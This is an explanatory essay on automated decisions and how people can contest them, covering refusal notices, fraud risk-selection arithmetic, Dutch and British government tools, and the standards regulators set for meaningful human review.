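In a 2019 online experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 199 people tried to understand an algorithm for university admissions. Participants understood it better if they could see its inner workings, and better still if they could change an applicant's details and watch the result, though this took longer. Their trust in the algorithm's decisions did not depend on which version they saw or how well they understood it. This is disappointing for an organisation that hopes explanations will win people over, but quite good for the people affected, because they can understand a decision and still think it is wrong.

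In 2023 Yurrita and colleagues studied how fair 267 people found the handling of an imaginary loan application. They varied whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether applicants could contest the result. Explanations made people rate the information as fairer, and being able to contest the result made them rate the procedure as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. This suggests that telling applicants in a refusal letter that staff oversee the system may do little even for the organisation's image, and that offering a way to challenge the result does more.

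The style of an explanation seems to matter less than its existence. In three experiments published in 2018, Binns, Veale and four co-authors compared ways of explaining decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. The style of explanation affected participants' sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles. When each participant saw only one, the situation mattered more than the style. This second result is more relevant to real applicants, who normally get one letter.

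None of these three studies counted real appeals. Perceived fairness is a poor substitute for that count, because an explanation that makes a refusal feel fair might persuade Nadia to accept it even though the debt behind it is false.

Evidence on what people do after reading an official notice has to come from outside algorithmic decisions. Bhargava and Manoli reported in 2015 on an experiment with the US tax authority, which wrote to 35,050 people who had failed to claim a tax credit despite an earlier letter. A simpler notice raised the share who claimed from about 14 to 23 per cent, and showing how much money they could claim raised it further. Messages meant to reduce stigma or to make claiming seem less trouble did not. Sending a second letter also helped in itself, since many people who had ignored the first one replied.

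Linos and colleagues later tried to increase claims for the same credit in California, in six experiments published in 2022 with about a million observations. They varied the content, design, sender and channel of the messages, but none of these changes made a detectable difference. People in the first experiment had already filed a tax return and only had to send back a short form, whereas many of those in California would have had to file a return first. A clear notice therefore seems to work when people have little left to do after reading it.

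Timing can matter too. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) worked with New York City on summonses for minor offences. The city moved the court date and place to the top of the form and stated what would happen to people who didn't come, and failures to appear fell by 13 per cent. Text message reminders reduced them by 21 per cent. These are relative reductions, and people who risk arrest have a stronger motive to act than people who were refused a phone. Still, a reminder costs almost nothing, and a bank could easily send one to every refused applicant who hasn't opened the first message.

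### Two notices for one refused phone contract

Suppose Nadia gets the loan for her van after all, but nobody corrects the credit agency's file. She then applies for a £10-a-month phone contract, and the operator's software rejects her application because of the same false debt. The table compares a typical vague notice with one she could use. The company names are invented.

| Part of the notice | Vague version | Usable version |
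|---|---|---|
| The decision | "We are unable to proceed with your application at this time." | "We refused your application for a £10-a-month contract. Software made this decision, and no person looked at it." |
| The decisive fact | "You did not meet our acceptance criteria." | "The reason was an unpaid bill of £180 to Larkfield Mobile from March 2024. Without it, we would have accepted you." |
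| The source | "We may use data from third parties." | "The record came from your file at Tarn Credit Data. Here is how to correct it." |
| Useful evidence | Nothing | "If you have paid, send us a receipt, a bank statement or a letter from Larkfield. If you have none of these, tell us what happened." |
| Reaching a human | "Please see our privacy policy for your rights." | "Reply to this message or call us. Someone who can change the decision will look at your case." |
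| The deadline | Nothing | "You can ask at any time, and we will answer within a month. We can hold this price until 30 June." |
| What happens meanwhile | Nothing | "The refusal stands for now. You can use a pay-as-you-go SIM and move your number later. Asking for a review will not affect your credit file." |

The second row makes the biggest difference. Nadia can't check "acceptance criteria", but she can go straight to the receipt if the notice gives a sum, a creditor and a date. As with the loan, the operator should not pick a reason that is true but less useful, such as the price. A sensible rule is to list every recorded fact whose correction would have reversed the decision. If no single correction would have reversed it, the notice should give the few facts that counted most.

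The source matters because the operator can't correct the agency's file, and the next company may rely on the same file. The comment filed on Colorado's rules, which Contestability summarises, also separates correcting a record from questioning an inference drawn from it. Nadia needs to correct a record, while someone who did miss the payment but was in hospital that month needs to question the inference. The invitation to "tell us what happened" lets that person explain.

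The line about evidence spares people from guessing what might persuade a reviewer, but supplying evidence must not become a condition of getting a review. People lose receipts, and the operator can ask the agency or the creditor more easily than they can. British law also lets people give their side without documents.

Replying to the message is the shortest route to a human that the operator can offer. The vague version sends Nadia to a privacy policy, where she has to find the right paragraph and an address, then work out how to word her request. More than a quarter of the Dutch respondents who didn't complain didn't know where or how to, and the American tax experiments suggest that each extra task makes some people give up. The operator has to send the message from an address that accepts replies, which many companies don't do, and make sure that someone reads them.

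The last two rows help Nadia decide whether a review is worth the wait. The month is the normal legal limit for the operator's answer, and because the price is held, she loses little by asking. The Colorado comment likewise proposes protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending. For a phone contract, a temporary SIM would be enough protection. If software stopped someone's wages or benefits, the organisation would need to consider continuing the payments until the review was finished, and the notice should say whether they will continue.

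A message this specific could reveal a person's debt to a partner or flatmate who reads it. The operator could show the details only after a login, but some people won't take that extra step. A reasonable compromise is to state the refusal and how to reach a human in the message, and put the details of the debt behind a link.

### Would clearer notices invite pointless appeals?

Organisations have a serious objection. If every refusal comes with an easy way to reach a human, people with real unpaid debts will use it too, because they have nothing to lose by asking. Their requests will delay the answer to Nadia's request.

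The usable notice is likely to bring more requests, but staff time per corrected mistake is a better measure than the number of requests. Suppose an operator refuses 2,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. With the vague notice, 5 per cent of both groups ask for a review, so the operator gets 100 requests, 5 of them with merit. With the usable notice, 40 per cent of the wrongly refused ask, because they can see the mistake, and so do 15 per cent of the others. The operator then gets 325 requests, 40 of them with merit. Requests without merit triple from 95 to 285. But if each review takes 20 minutes and the reviewer spots every mistake, the staff time spent on each wrong refusal corrected falls from 6.7 hours to about 2.7.

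This result depends heavily on the invented percentages. If the new notice had increased requests from both groups by the same factor, each correction would have cost as much as before. This could easily happen to a company that adds a large "appeal" button but still gives no reasons, because the button encourages everyone equally. A specific reason affects the two groups differently, since someone who reads about a debt she knows she owes has less cause to ask for a review. The ICO's remark that unclear explanations lead to unnecessary reviews rests on the same idea.

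A related worry is that people will use the information to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that regulators should question this claim because secrecy also protects organisations from scrutiny of their own choices. They define gaming as behaviour that wins people outcomes they don't deserve, so using the information to avoid an unjustified refusal doesn't count. They are writing about disclosure, not appeals, but their point also applies to "pointless" requests, because an organisation that would rather not pay for reviewers has an interest in calling requests pointless.

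They accept that the risk is sometimes real and propose giving different information to different audiences. Nadia's notice already does this, since it describes one entry in her file and reveals nothing about the scoring formula, which the operator could show to a regulator instead. Fraud checks are harder. If a bank tells a customer that it froze her account because she made three transfers just under a reporting limit, the explanation helps an innocent customer account for the transfers but also shows a guilty one how to avoid the check. In such cases, the bank could give a vaguer reason and still offer the same quick route to a human, who can ask about the transfers without revealing the rule.

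An operator that fears too many requests for review can test the new notice instead of relying on invented percentages. For three months, it can send the new notice to a random tenth of the people it refuses and the old one to the rest, then compare how often each group requests a review and what share of those requests are justified.

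## Sending flagged cases to a human

Tax offices and benefit agencies get too many cases to read them all, so many rely on risk selection, which can send a case to a human reviewer even if the person affected never opens a letter. Whether this treats people fairly depends largely on the agency's choices about what score triggers a flag, how long staff spend on each case, what they know about the flag, and whether payments stop while the case is pending.

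### Ten thousand claims

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 3 per cent are fraudulent. Its model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones:

300 × 0.80 = 240 correct flags

9,700 × 0.05 = 485 mistaken flags

The model wrongly flags only one honest claimant in twenty, but honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by more than thirty to one, so two-thirds of the 725 people it flags are honest. A real British system that flagged housing benefit claims for possible fraud or error did about as badly. Over three years, about two-thirds of the claims it flagged as high risk turned out to be legitimate, according to figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and reported by the Guardian in June 2024.

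The agency has to decide how long its officers should spend on each flag.

| | 5 minutes a case | 40 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time for all 725 flags | 60 hours | 483 hours |
| Part of that spent on honest claimants | 40 hours | 323 hours |
| Time two full-time officers need to finish | Less than a week | About seven weeks |

An officer with five minutes for a case can check that the claim fits the pattern that triggered the flag, but every flagged claim does. She can ring the landlord or ask the claimant for a payslip if she has 40 minutes.

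If the officers presume that everyone flagged is guilty, the agency refuses two honest people for every fraudster. A milder presumption also does damage. If hurried officers refuse all 240 fraudulent claims and one in five of the honest ones, 97 honest people lose their benefit and the agency records 337 cases of fraud. If it then trains the next version of the model on those records, 29 per cent of the cases labelled as fraud in the training data will be honest claims.

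Stopping payments as soon as the software flags a claim hurts all 485 honest claimants. Careful reviews then prolong the harm, because the last claimants wait seven weeks instead of one. Suppose the benefit is £100 a week and the average wait is three and a half weeks. Paying everyone during the review would give fraudsters about £84,000, some of which the agency could recover. Stopping everyone's payments would withhold about £170,000 from honest claimants, some of whom would fall behind on rent. The agency should normally keep paying unless it has other evidence against a claimant.

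### The threshold, the queue and random cases

The agency can spend more time on each review if it flags fewer people. With a stricter threshold, the model might catch 60 per cent of the fraud and flag only 1 per cent of honest claims, giving 180 correct flags and 97 mistaken ones. At 40 minutes each, those 277 reviews would take 185 hours. The agency would miss 120 fraudulent claims instead of 60, so the choice of threshold depends on how the agency weighs lost money against the harm to honest people. Managers can't get that judgement from a model, and they should record who made it and why.

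Officers find fraud fastest if they review the flagged cases with the highest scores first, but then the people with the lowest scores, who are the most likely to be honest, wait longest. If payments have stopped, it would be fairer to start with the people who have the least to live on.

Agencies can also send reviewers some randomly chosen claims. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), recommends random samples in its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which explains what it expects of the country's tax administration. Comparing the flagged cases with a random sample can show whether the software picks out one group too often. The AP also expects the administration to show that its software finds more violations than random checks alone. The model in the example easily meets this standard, since 725 random claims would contain only about 22 fraudulent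 ones.

Adding random cases to the flagged ones can also make officers less suspicious, provided nobody labels them. If the agency adds 100, an officer knows that some of her files are there by chance. At 40 minutes each, they take another 67 hours to review. But they reveal little about the fraud that the model misses, because only 60 of the 9,275 unflagged claims are fraudulent and a sample of 100 would often contain none.

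Another way to save time is to send the officer only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which questions deserve an expert's attention. Under their simplest assumptions, the value of asking a human about one factor is

(how much the human's extra information matters to the outcome)² × (how much human judgments vary in ways the AI can't predict).

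An AI needs little human help with a factor it always scores too high by the same amount, because a formula can correct the error. It needs more help when it gives nearly everyone the same score, if the factor matters. In a test of this rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, human judgments on three of ten aspects predicted the papers' review scores about as well as judgments on all ten.

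For a benefit claim, this would mean asking the officer to find out whether two people really live together, rather than to add up the rent again. The test is only weak evidence for that use, because a language model extracted the human judgments from old reviews, and a scientist submitting a paper has less to hide than someone making a fraudulent claim.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax administration, which then also paid out benefits, used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit. Amnesty International described it in a 2021 report, *Xenophobic Machines*. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores by hand, but nobody told them why an application had scored highly. Not having Dutch nationality was one of the factors that could raise the score.

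An official who has a high score and no explanation can't check whether the suspicion is justified. She can only search the whole file for mistakes, and a long form often contains one. If she had seen "not a Dutch national" among the reasons, she could have disregarded it or complained to a manager. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

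The model was only one part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters and the government resigned. Officials also read the law harshly and demanded back whole years of benefit over small errors, so human review gave little protection even to a parent whose only fault was a missing document.

Hiding the flag can help the official judge each file with an open mind, and it is necessary if random cases are to go unlabelled. But an official who knows nothing about the flag may miss the one inconsistency that justified it, and she can't tell whether the reason for it was sensible or discriminatory. An agency could get most of both benefits by having her form a first view of the file, then showing her why it was selected and asking whether that reason holds in this case. This takes longer and is hardly possible in five minutes.

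### Five conditions for risk selection

In March 2024 the Dutch government's lawyers advised that the GDPR's ban on automated decisions applied broadly to selection software. The junior finance minister asked the AP for its opinion, which it gave in October in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The AP took a milder view. A public body may use automated risk selection without a specific law, but only on five conditions:

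1. It has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it beforehand.
2. It checks periodically whether the selection discriminates in practice.
3. Being selected has consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.
4. The selection has no other significant effects that happen automatically.
5. The person can know about the selection.

The third condition makes the human's work the main safeguard. According to the AP, the official must know how the selection rule works and check whether the assumption behind it is true of this person. For example, if a tax office selects first-time home owners because they often make mistakes in their returns, the official has to find out whether this home owner made one. The officials who examined childcare claims without knowing why the claims had been selected could not have met that standard.

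The AP doesn't normally consider it significant if someone faces extra questions, a later tax bill, a higher chance that the tax office will find a real mistake, or even a full inspection of their books as a self-employed person, although a person who has to spend a month looking for old invoices might. It does consider an unannounced home visit significant. If officials visit every address on a list without knowing how the software compiled it, the computer has in effect decided on the visits, and they are unlawful unless a specific law allows them. Automatically stopping someone's benefit would surely be at least as serious.

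Repeated checks can also become significant. In its 2025 explanation to the tax administration, the AP worried that the same rule might every year select chronically ill or disabled people who have low incomes and deduct high medical costs. It cited an Amsterdam court case in which the software had selected a woman's return because officials had corrected an earlier one and because her care and travel costs were high for her income. One correction can therefore make the next inspection more likely, even if the person has since done nothing wrong.

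The fourth condition mainly covers what happens to the flag afterwards. An agency may not automatically store a list of risky people or share it with other authorities unless a specific law allows it. Information can easily spread even from a well-meant system, as the Dutch benefits agency shows. Since 2022 the agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, and the algorithm had found most of them. But in 2025 national auditors found that fraud investigators could read the advisers' notes, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The agency still uses the algorithm and hasn't put it on the public register.

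The AP wants agencies to flag cases for the citizen's benefit too. The system should flag a case if the data suggest that someone has made a mistake that costs them money. It should also send an unexpectedly large bill to an official first if paying it could force the person to take an irreversible step, so that the person can give their side before the decision.

The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt criticised the opinion in a Dutch law journal, arguing that the five conditions are hard to derive from Article 22 and that the AP overlooked the right to private life, on which the court had relied in the SyRI case. Two junior ministers, Van Marum and Struycken (2025), replied to her article in answers to parliament in July 2025, published in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*. They accepted that the conditions don't quite match Article 22, and explained that the conditions apply to selections outside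 its ban. This is a reasonable reading, but the conditions then rest on a regulator's opinion together with general data protection and administrative law. Çapkurt's second objection is harder to answer, because an official's later involvement doesn't undo the intrusion of profiling everyone. The AP itself points out that software that marks 1 per cent of applicants as risky has also profiled the other 99 per cent.

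### A hundred tools at the Dutch tax administration

In March 2025 the AP asked the tax administration about the selection tools it was using. The answers, which the AP summarised in August, covered more than 100 tools, the oldest dating from about 1994. The administration reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of them and none for nearly 15 per cent, and didn't know whether the rest had any.

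The missing 15 per cent aren't necessarily unlawful, since a tool doesn't need human involvement if its output has no significant effect. The reported involvement doesn't prove much either. The AP told the administration to find out whether it was meaningful, and warned that time pressure or an unclear system could turn an official's decision into a solely automated one.

The other answers make it doubtful that officials could have judged the flags well. For 40 per cent of the tools, staff had based the selection criteria on general experience, and for nearly 15 per cent more, nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. Fewer than 10 per cent used criteria based on statistical analysis. An official can hardly check whether an assumption holds for one taxpayer if her employer can't say why it made the assumption.

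The AP asked for a plan by 1 December 2025, and the administration delivered one on time. According to *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025), the administration would test 40 of its 102 tools by the end of 2026, including the 13 it had given high or very high priority. It couldn't yet rank 23 tools, because nobody had stated how many tax returns they affected. Each early test would take an estimated 264 working days, more than a year's work for one person. The administration would also use the results of random checks to judge whether the selections worked.

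The plan does not cover correcting past decisions made with tools that fail the test. Someone selected by a faulty rule in 2022 may therefore never learn that the rule was faulty, even if the administration fixes it. This limit is understandable when a single test takes so long, but the administration will need a separate plan for those people.

In February 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) called the plan a solid basis whose success depended on how the administration carried it out. In its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the AP also warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement. In the annex, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, it questioned the plan's definition of meaningful human involvement, which relied heavily on whether an official could judge that a selection was justified. The software can have good reason to flag a return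 that turns out to be correct. The AP wanted the official to be able to decide the case itself, with all the relevant data and the power to change the result.

To test whether a tool selects too many people of a certain origin, for example, the administration may need to know people's origin, which is sensitive data. This obstacle has become smaller because the AP now accepts the use of such data for discrimination checks in exceptional cases, according to *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026).

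By November 2026 the administration still couldn't show that human involvement was meaningful. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the AP examined the administration's data protection on twelve points and found that it fell short on ten. A spokesperson said it would take several more years to put everything in order. After two years of close supervision, the administration ought to have some evidence that officials think before approving flags, though the lack of such evidence doesn't prove that they don't.

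Other Dutch agencies give a more reassuring account. In June 2026 the interior ministry wrote to parliament about a study of public bodies that use risk selection. Its letter, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), reports that an employee always examines a flagged file before any decision with legal effects, and concludes that human involvement is always meaningful. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the officials in the childcare scandal examined files too. The ministry also cautions that the study was too limited to generalise from.

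The same agencies told the researchers that their decisions don't mention the risk selection, although some were working on changing this. Under the AP's interpretation, the agencies were failing the fifth condition.

### Two British tools

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. An advance is a loan for people who can't manage until their first benefit payment, which normally arrives after about five weeks. Even a short check can be serious for these applicants because it delays money they need immediately.

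The department maintains that a caseworker always reviews the available information and makes the decision. In July 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that the department had only a limited ability to test the model for unfair effects, partly because many claimants don't answer optional questions about their background. In December 2024 the Guardian published parts of an internal analysis from February 2024, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected. The department had not tested for disparities by other characteristics, such as race. It considered the system reasonable and proportionate because humans made the final decisions. The charity accused the department of hurting people first and fixing the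 problem later.

The department's defence addresses only part of the problem. A careful caseworker can prevent a wrongful refusal, but the person has still spent days waiting. If the model flags one nationality more often without good reason, honest people of that nationality are delayed more often, however well the caseworker does her job.

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends next steps to officials in immigration cases, including enforcement action against people facing removal from the country. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool after a long dispute over access, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation, while those who accepted it only had to click a button and confirm an update to other records. The Home Office described the tool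 as a rules-based system for prioritising work and said that a person reviewed every recommendation.

Nobody specifically told migrants that the tool had processed their cases. Privacy International worried that officials would rubber-stamp its recommendations, and without a notice, a migrant's lawyer would have little reason to ask whether an official had done so. The Home Office could reduce the risk by requiring officials to write one sentence explaining why they accepted a recommendation, as well as when they reject one.

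If the caseworkers' involvement is meaningful, neither tool triggers the British duties on solely automated decisions. People may still have a right to object when a public body uses their data for a public task. LOTI explains that the body must tell people about this right, and that after an objection it must stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Someone has to consider the objection, which can lead to a kind of human review. But an agency can often cite fraud prevention as a compelling ground, and people are unlikely to object to a tool they have never heard of.

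Critics of risk profiling want much tighter limits. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that its use has systematically led to human rights violations in policing, social security and migration. The arithmetic supports some of that concern, because even a fairly accurate model flags many innocent people when fraud is rare. But without automated selection, an agency would have to check everyone, check at random or rely on officials' hunches, which can also discriminate and leave less of a record. Comparing a tax return with an employer's figures seems much easier to defend than using a model to predict dishonesty from someone's personal characteristics.

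### Would telling people help fraudsters?

The AP accepts that explaining a selection can help fraudsters avoid the checks. If disclosure would seriously endanger the purpose of the check, an agency may withhold the information at first, but it must normally give the reason for the selection by the time of its final decision. Parliament could pass a law allowing vaguer reasons where supervision requires them, but as of October 2024 the AP knew of no such law.

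How much a fraudster gains depends on what the agency reveals. If it tells a taxpayer that his reported income didn't match his employer's figures, he can't do much with that information, because he doesn't control the employer's records. If it announces that it checks first-time home owners because they often make mistakes, some will reread their returns before sending them. But it should keep exact limits secret, such as 200 hours of childcare a month, and tell the parent only that the hours were unusually high.

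The strongest argument for secrecy is organised fraud. A gang that submits hundreds of claims under stolen names can compare the refusals and work out the rule behind them, even if the reasons given are vague. If the agency has evidence that a claim uses a stolen identity, it could reasonably say only that software selected the claim and that an officer examined it. An honest claimant flagged by mistake would still know that there was something to contest.

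Random checks help here too. If an agency regularly checks some claims at random, it can tell everyone at the start of a check that it has selected their claim, without revealing whether the model suspected them. It can wait to give the reason until it announces its decision, when most fraudsters in the pile will already know they have been caught. In the example, 485 of the 725 people who would get that explanation are honest. The 60 fraudsters whom the model missed would get no letter.

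Secrecy also harms people who suspect they are on a list. Two Dutch citizens asked the finance minister whether they appeared on the tax administration's blacklists. The Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026) reports that the country's highest administrative court ordered him to decide again on 30 September 2026, partly because he hadn't searched a digital vault and other restricted systems. Van Marum and Struycken conceded that people can't tell what part risk selection played in a decision unless the authorities are open about it. They still refused parliament's request to publish all the government's profiling algorithms, but said they wanted high-impact ones on the public register.

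The tax administration has been considering whether a privacy statement and an entry in that register are enough. They don't meet the fifth condition as the AP explained it in 2024, because a taxpayer can't learn from either one why the software selected her return. The AP planned an investigation for the second half of 2026 into how the administration informs people.

When the British benefits department released its analysis of the advances model, it also used the fraud argument to black out which age groups and nationalities the model selected more often. It said fraudsters could exploit the details, and a gang with stolen identities might indeed choose names from a group that the model rarely flags. But the same details would have shown which groups of honest claimants were waiting longer for their money, and the department could have given the details to an independent auditor without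 publishing them.

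## What counts as a real review

An organisation can truthfully say that a human looked at a case even if that person lacked the information or the power to review it properly. The Dutch officials who examined flagged childcare claims had the files but didn't know why the software had picked them out. A reviewer at Nadia's bank might know exactly why the model refused the loan but have no way to change the result.

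A substantive review needs a reviewer with the power to change the result, the competence to judge it, the original facts, evidence from the person affected, and enough time. The reviewer should also be reasonably independent of the first decision and record her reasons. No single law contains this whole list, which comes mainly from four sources written for different purposes.

The ICO's draft guidance covers reviews that people request after an automated decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published its guidance on human involvement before a decision that July. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, and its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) covers people who monitor automated systems while they run. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems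 to design them so that people can oversee them.

These differences in timing matter less than they seem. In its August 2025 letter to the tax administration, the AP treated what makes a review meaningful as the same before and after a decision.

### The power to change the result

A reviewer may have formal authority but be unable to use it. In an example from the AP's draft, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to make changes in the system.

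Other reviewers know how to change the result but are afraid to. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the software but rarely did. According to the EDPS, advisers had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The AP's draft adds that a handbook told advisers the system recorded every change, and that a trainer warned them the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

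An employer can also leave reviewers' authority intact but tell them which way to use it. The draft describes a hypothetical firm that handles claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests writing the power to override into the reviewer's job description and letting staff halt the whole system, without reprisals, if they suspect a wider fault. The AP's draft says organisations should not punish reviewers for mistakes, but adds that reviewers may still face consequences for incorrect decisions. An underwriter couldn't tell from this what would happen to her if she approved Nadia's loan and Nadia defaulted. It would be fairer to judge her on the quality of her reasons when she decided than on how the loan turned out.

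### Knowing the subject and knowing the software

The AP expects a reviewer to be able to make the decision herself and to understand, at least in outline, how the software reached its result. Few people are good at both. An experienced underwriter may not know how much a small phone debt affects the model's result, and a data scientist who knows this may be a poor judge of who can afford a loan. In its draft, the AP suggests that they work as a team in such cases.

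The draft also offers questions for testing whether training has worked, such as whether the reviewer can say how the output would change if one variable changed, and whether she knows which groups the software flags more often and how often it is wrong. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on real examples of the system failing. It describes judges and police officers in the Basque Country who used a tool for predicting severe partner violence and often had too little training to know what to do with its scores.

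According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), some organisations that answered the Dutch consultation argued that if nobody can explain the algorithm to the reviewer, no amount of training can make human intervention meaningful. This claim is too strong for a case like Nadia's, since anyone can compare a receipt with an unpaid debt. It is more convincing when the model refused an applicant because of hundreds of small factors, all recorded correctly. The reviewer would then have to assess the application from scratch or take the score on trust. An explanation doesn't always solve this. The EDPS warns that a simple and plausible explanation can make a reviewer more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

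### The facts behind the score, and the person's own

The AP would let the reviewer look beyond the data the system used, because the system may have lacked the decisive fact. The AP's draft mentions an amount that looks like fraud because someone misplaced a comma, and an address field left blank because the person's address is protected. In another example, software marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late on the day of a dentist's appointment.

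Nadia's case shows why the reviewer needs both the system's data and the person's own evidence. Suppose three people review her refusal. The first sees only that her score was 14 per cent and the limit was 10, and confirms the refusal. The second opens the credit file, finds the unpaid phone debt and confirms the refusal with more confidence, because the data seem to support the score. The third also reads Nadia's receipt and discovers that the debt is false. The second review looks thorough and would probably satisfy an auditor who checked only whether the reviewer had opened the file.

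In its draft, the AP is hesitant about asking people for more evidence, because a request can burden them and data protection law discourages collecting more than necessary. Both concerns are compatible with requiring reviewers to read whatever the person sends and to ask for more only if the answer could change the result.

The order in which a reviewer sees information can also matter. People tend to hold on to the first thing they learn, so a file that opens with "potential fraudster" or a red score can bias the reviewer from the start. The EDPS suggests that auditors check whether it would be better for reviewers to record their own view before seeing the software's output.

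### Too little time

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) warned the tax administration about time pressure, and the same warning appears in the press release for its final guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). But the AP's draft sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift and rest periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions, but gives no figures either.

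In the best-known allegation about review time, the news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx picked out claims in which the treatment was not on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

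At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Even if the doctors had spent almost no time on the obvious cases to leave time for difficult ones, they could have given two minutes to at most one claim in a hundred.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and procedures, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the check happens after treatment. A mismatch between two codes may need less thought than a disputed diagnosis. But the patient can still be left with the bill, and a doctor who never opens the file can't know whether the patient had an unusual reason for the test.

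Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others continue, including an argument based on health plans that left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. The judge found that the remaining allegations could support a claim but did not decide whether they were true.

Managers can cause the same problem by setting the wrong targets. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatched income data. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices sent rather than accuracy.

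### Independence from the first decision

If software refused Nadia's loan by itself, the reviewer has no earlier human decision to defend, but may still belong to the team that set the 10 per cent limit or report to someone who did. The ICO's criteria for reviewers don't mention this, whereas Colorado's August draft would exclude the original decision-maker and that person's subordinates from the review wherever feasible.

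For decisions with legal effects or a high impact, the EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person check the case independently. Suppose each reviewer misses one wrong refusal in five. If two work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If the second reads the first one's conclusion and accepts it, the pair will still miss one in five. Working separately doesn't help if both reviewers lack the same information. Without the receipt, two reviewers would confirm Nadia's refusal as easily as one.

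Article 14 of the AI Act requires review by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. It allows exceptions, for example in policing and border control, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

One item in the checklist could weaken a reviewer's authority. It recommends a formal escalation procedure for disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system whose output has a high confidence score. Tired reviewers will tend to agree with the software if they can do so with a click but need a meeting with senior management to disagree. Nadia's false debt would not lower the model's confidence score, so a reviewer trying to correct the error might have to go through this procedure.

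### Recorded reasons

In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how the human reviewed the decision. The AP goes a little further in its own draft, expecting reviewers to be able to justify accepting the software's result as well as rejecting it. The EDPS, in its checklist, asks organisations to record and analyse every override. A company that recorded and analysed only overrides would repeat the imbalance in the Home Office's immigration tool, where officials had to explain their decision only if they disagreed with the tool.

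A useful record can be short. In Nadia's case, it could read, "Receipt shows the £180 phone bill paid. Score without it is 8 per cent. Loan approved, credit agency told." That note is specific to her and another person could check it, whereas "Reviewed, decision upheld" would fit any case in the bank's files. The specific note takes perhaps a minute to write, which is reasonable for a decision about £8,000.

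### Why spot checks don't count

Random checks can't replace the review that a person requests, even with excellent reviewers, because the bank chooses which cases to check, as the ICO points out.

The EDPS objects to sampling for more practical reasons. Reviewers look at decisions after they have taken effect, and people outside the sample get no help. The checklist mentions 10 per cent as a possible sampling rate for auditing decision logs. At that rate, about nine in ten wrong refusals would never reach a reviewer. Sampling is still valuable for finding faults in the system, including those that affect people who never complain.

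### Where the standards differ

| | ICO draft | AP draft | EDPS paper and checklist | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Yes | Yes | Yes, and to halt the system | Yes, and to stop the system |
| Competence | Training and qualifications | Able to decide without the software | Expertise in the field, and training | Training and competence |
| Facts | All relevant data the system used | All relevant data, even if the system lacked them | Enough to evaluate the output | Enough to interpret the output |
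| The person's evidence | Reviewer considers it | Reviewer can consider it and may ask for more | An appeal route | Not mentioned |
| Time | Not mentioned | Enough, without a figure | A workload limit, without a figure | Not mentioned |
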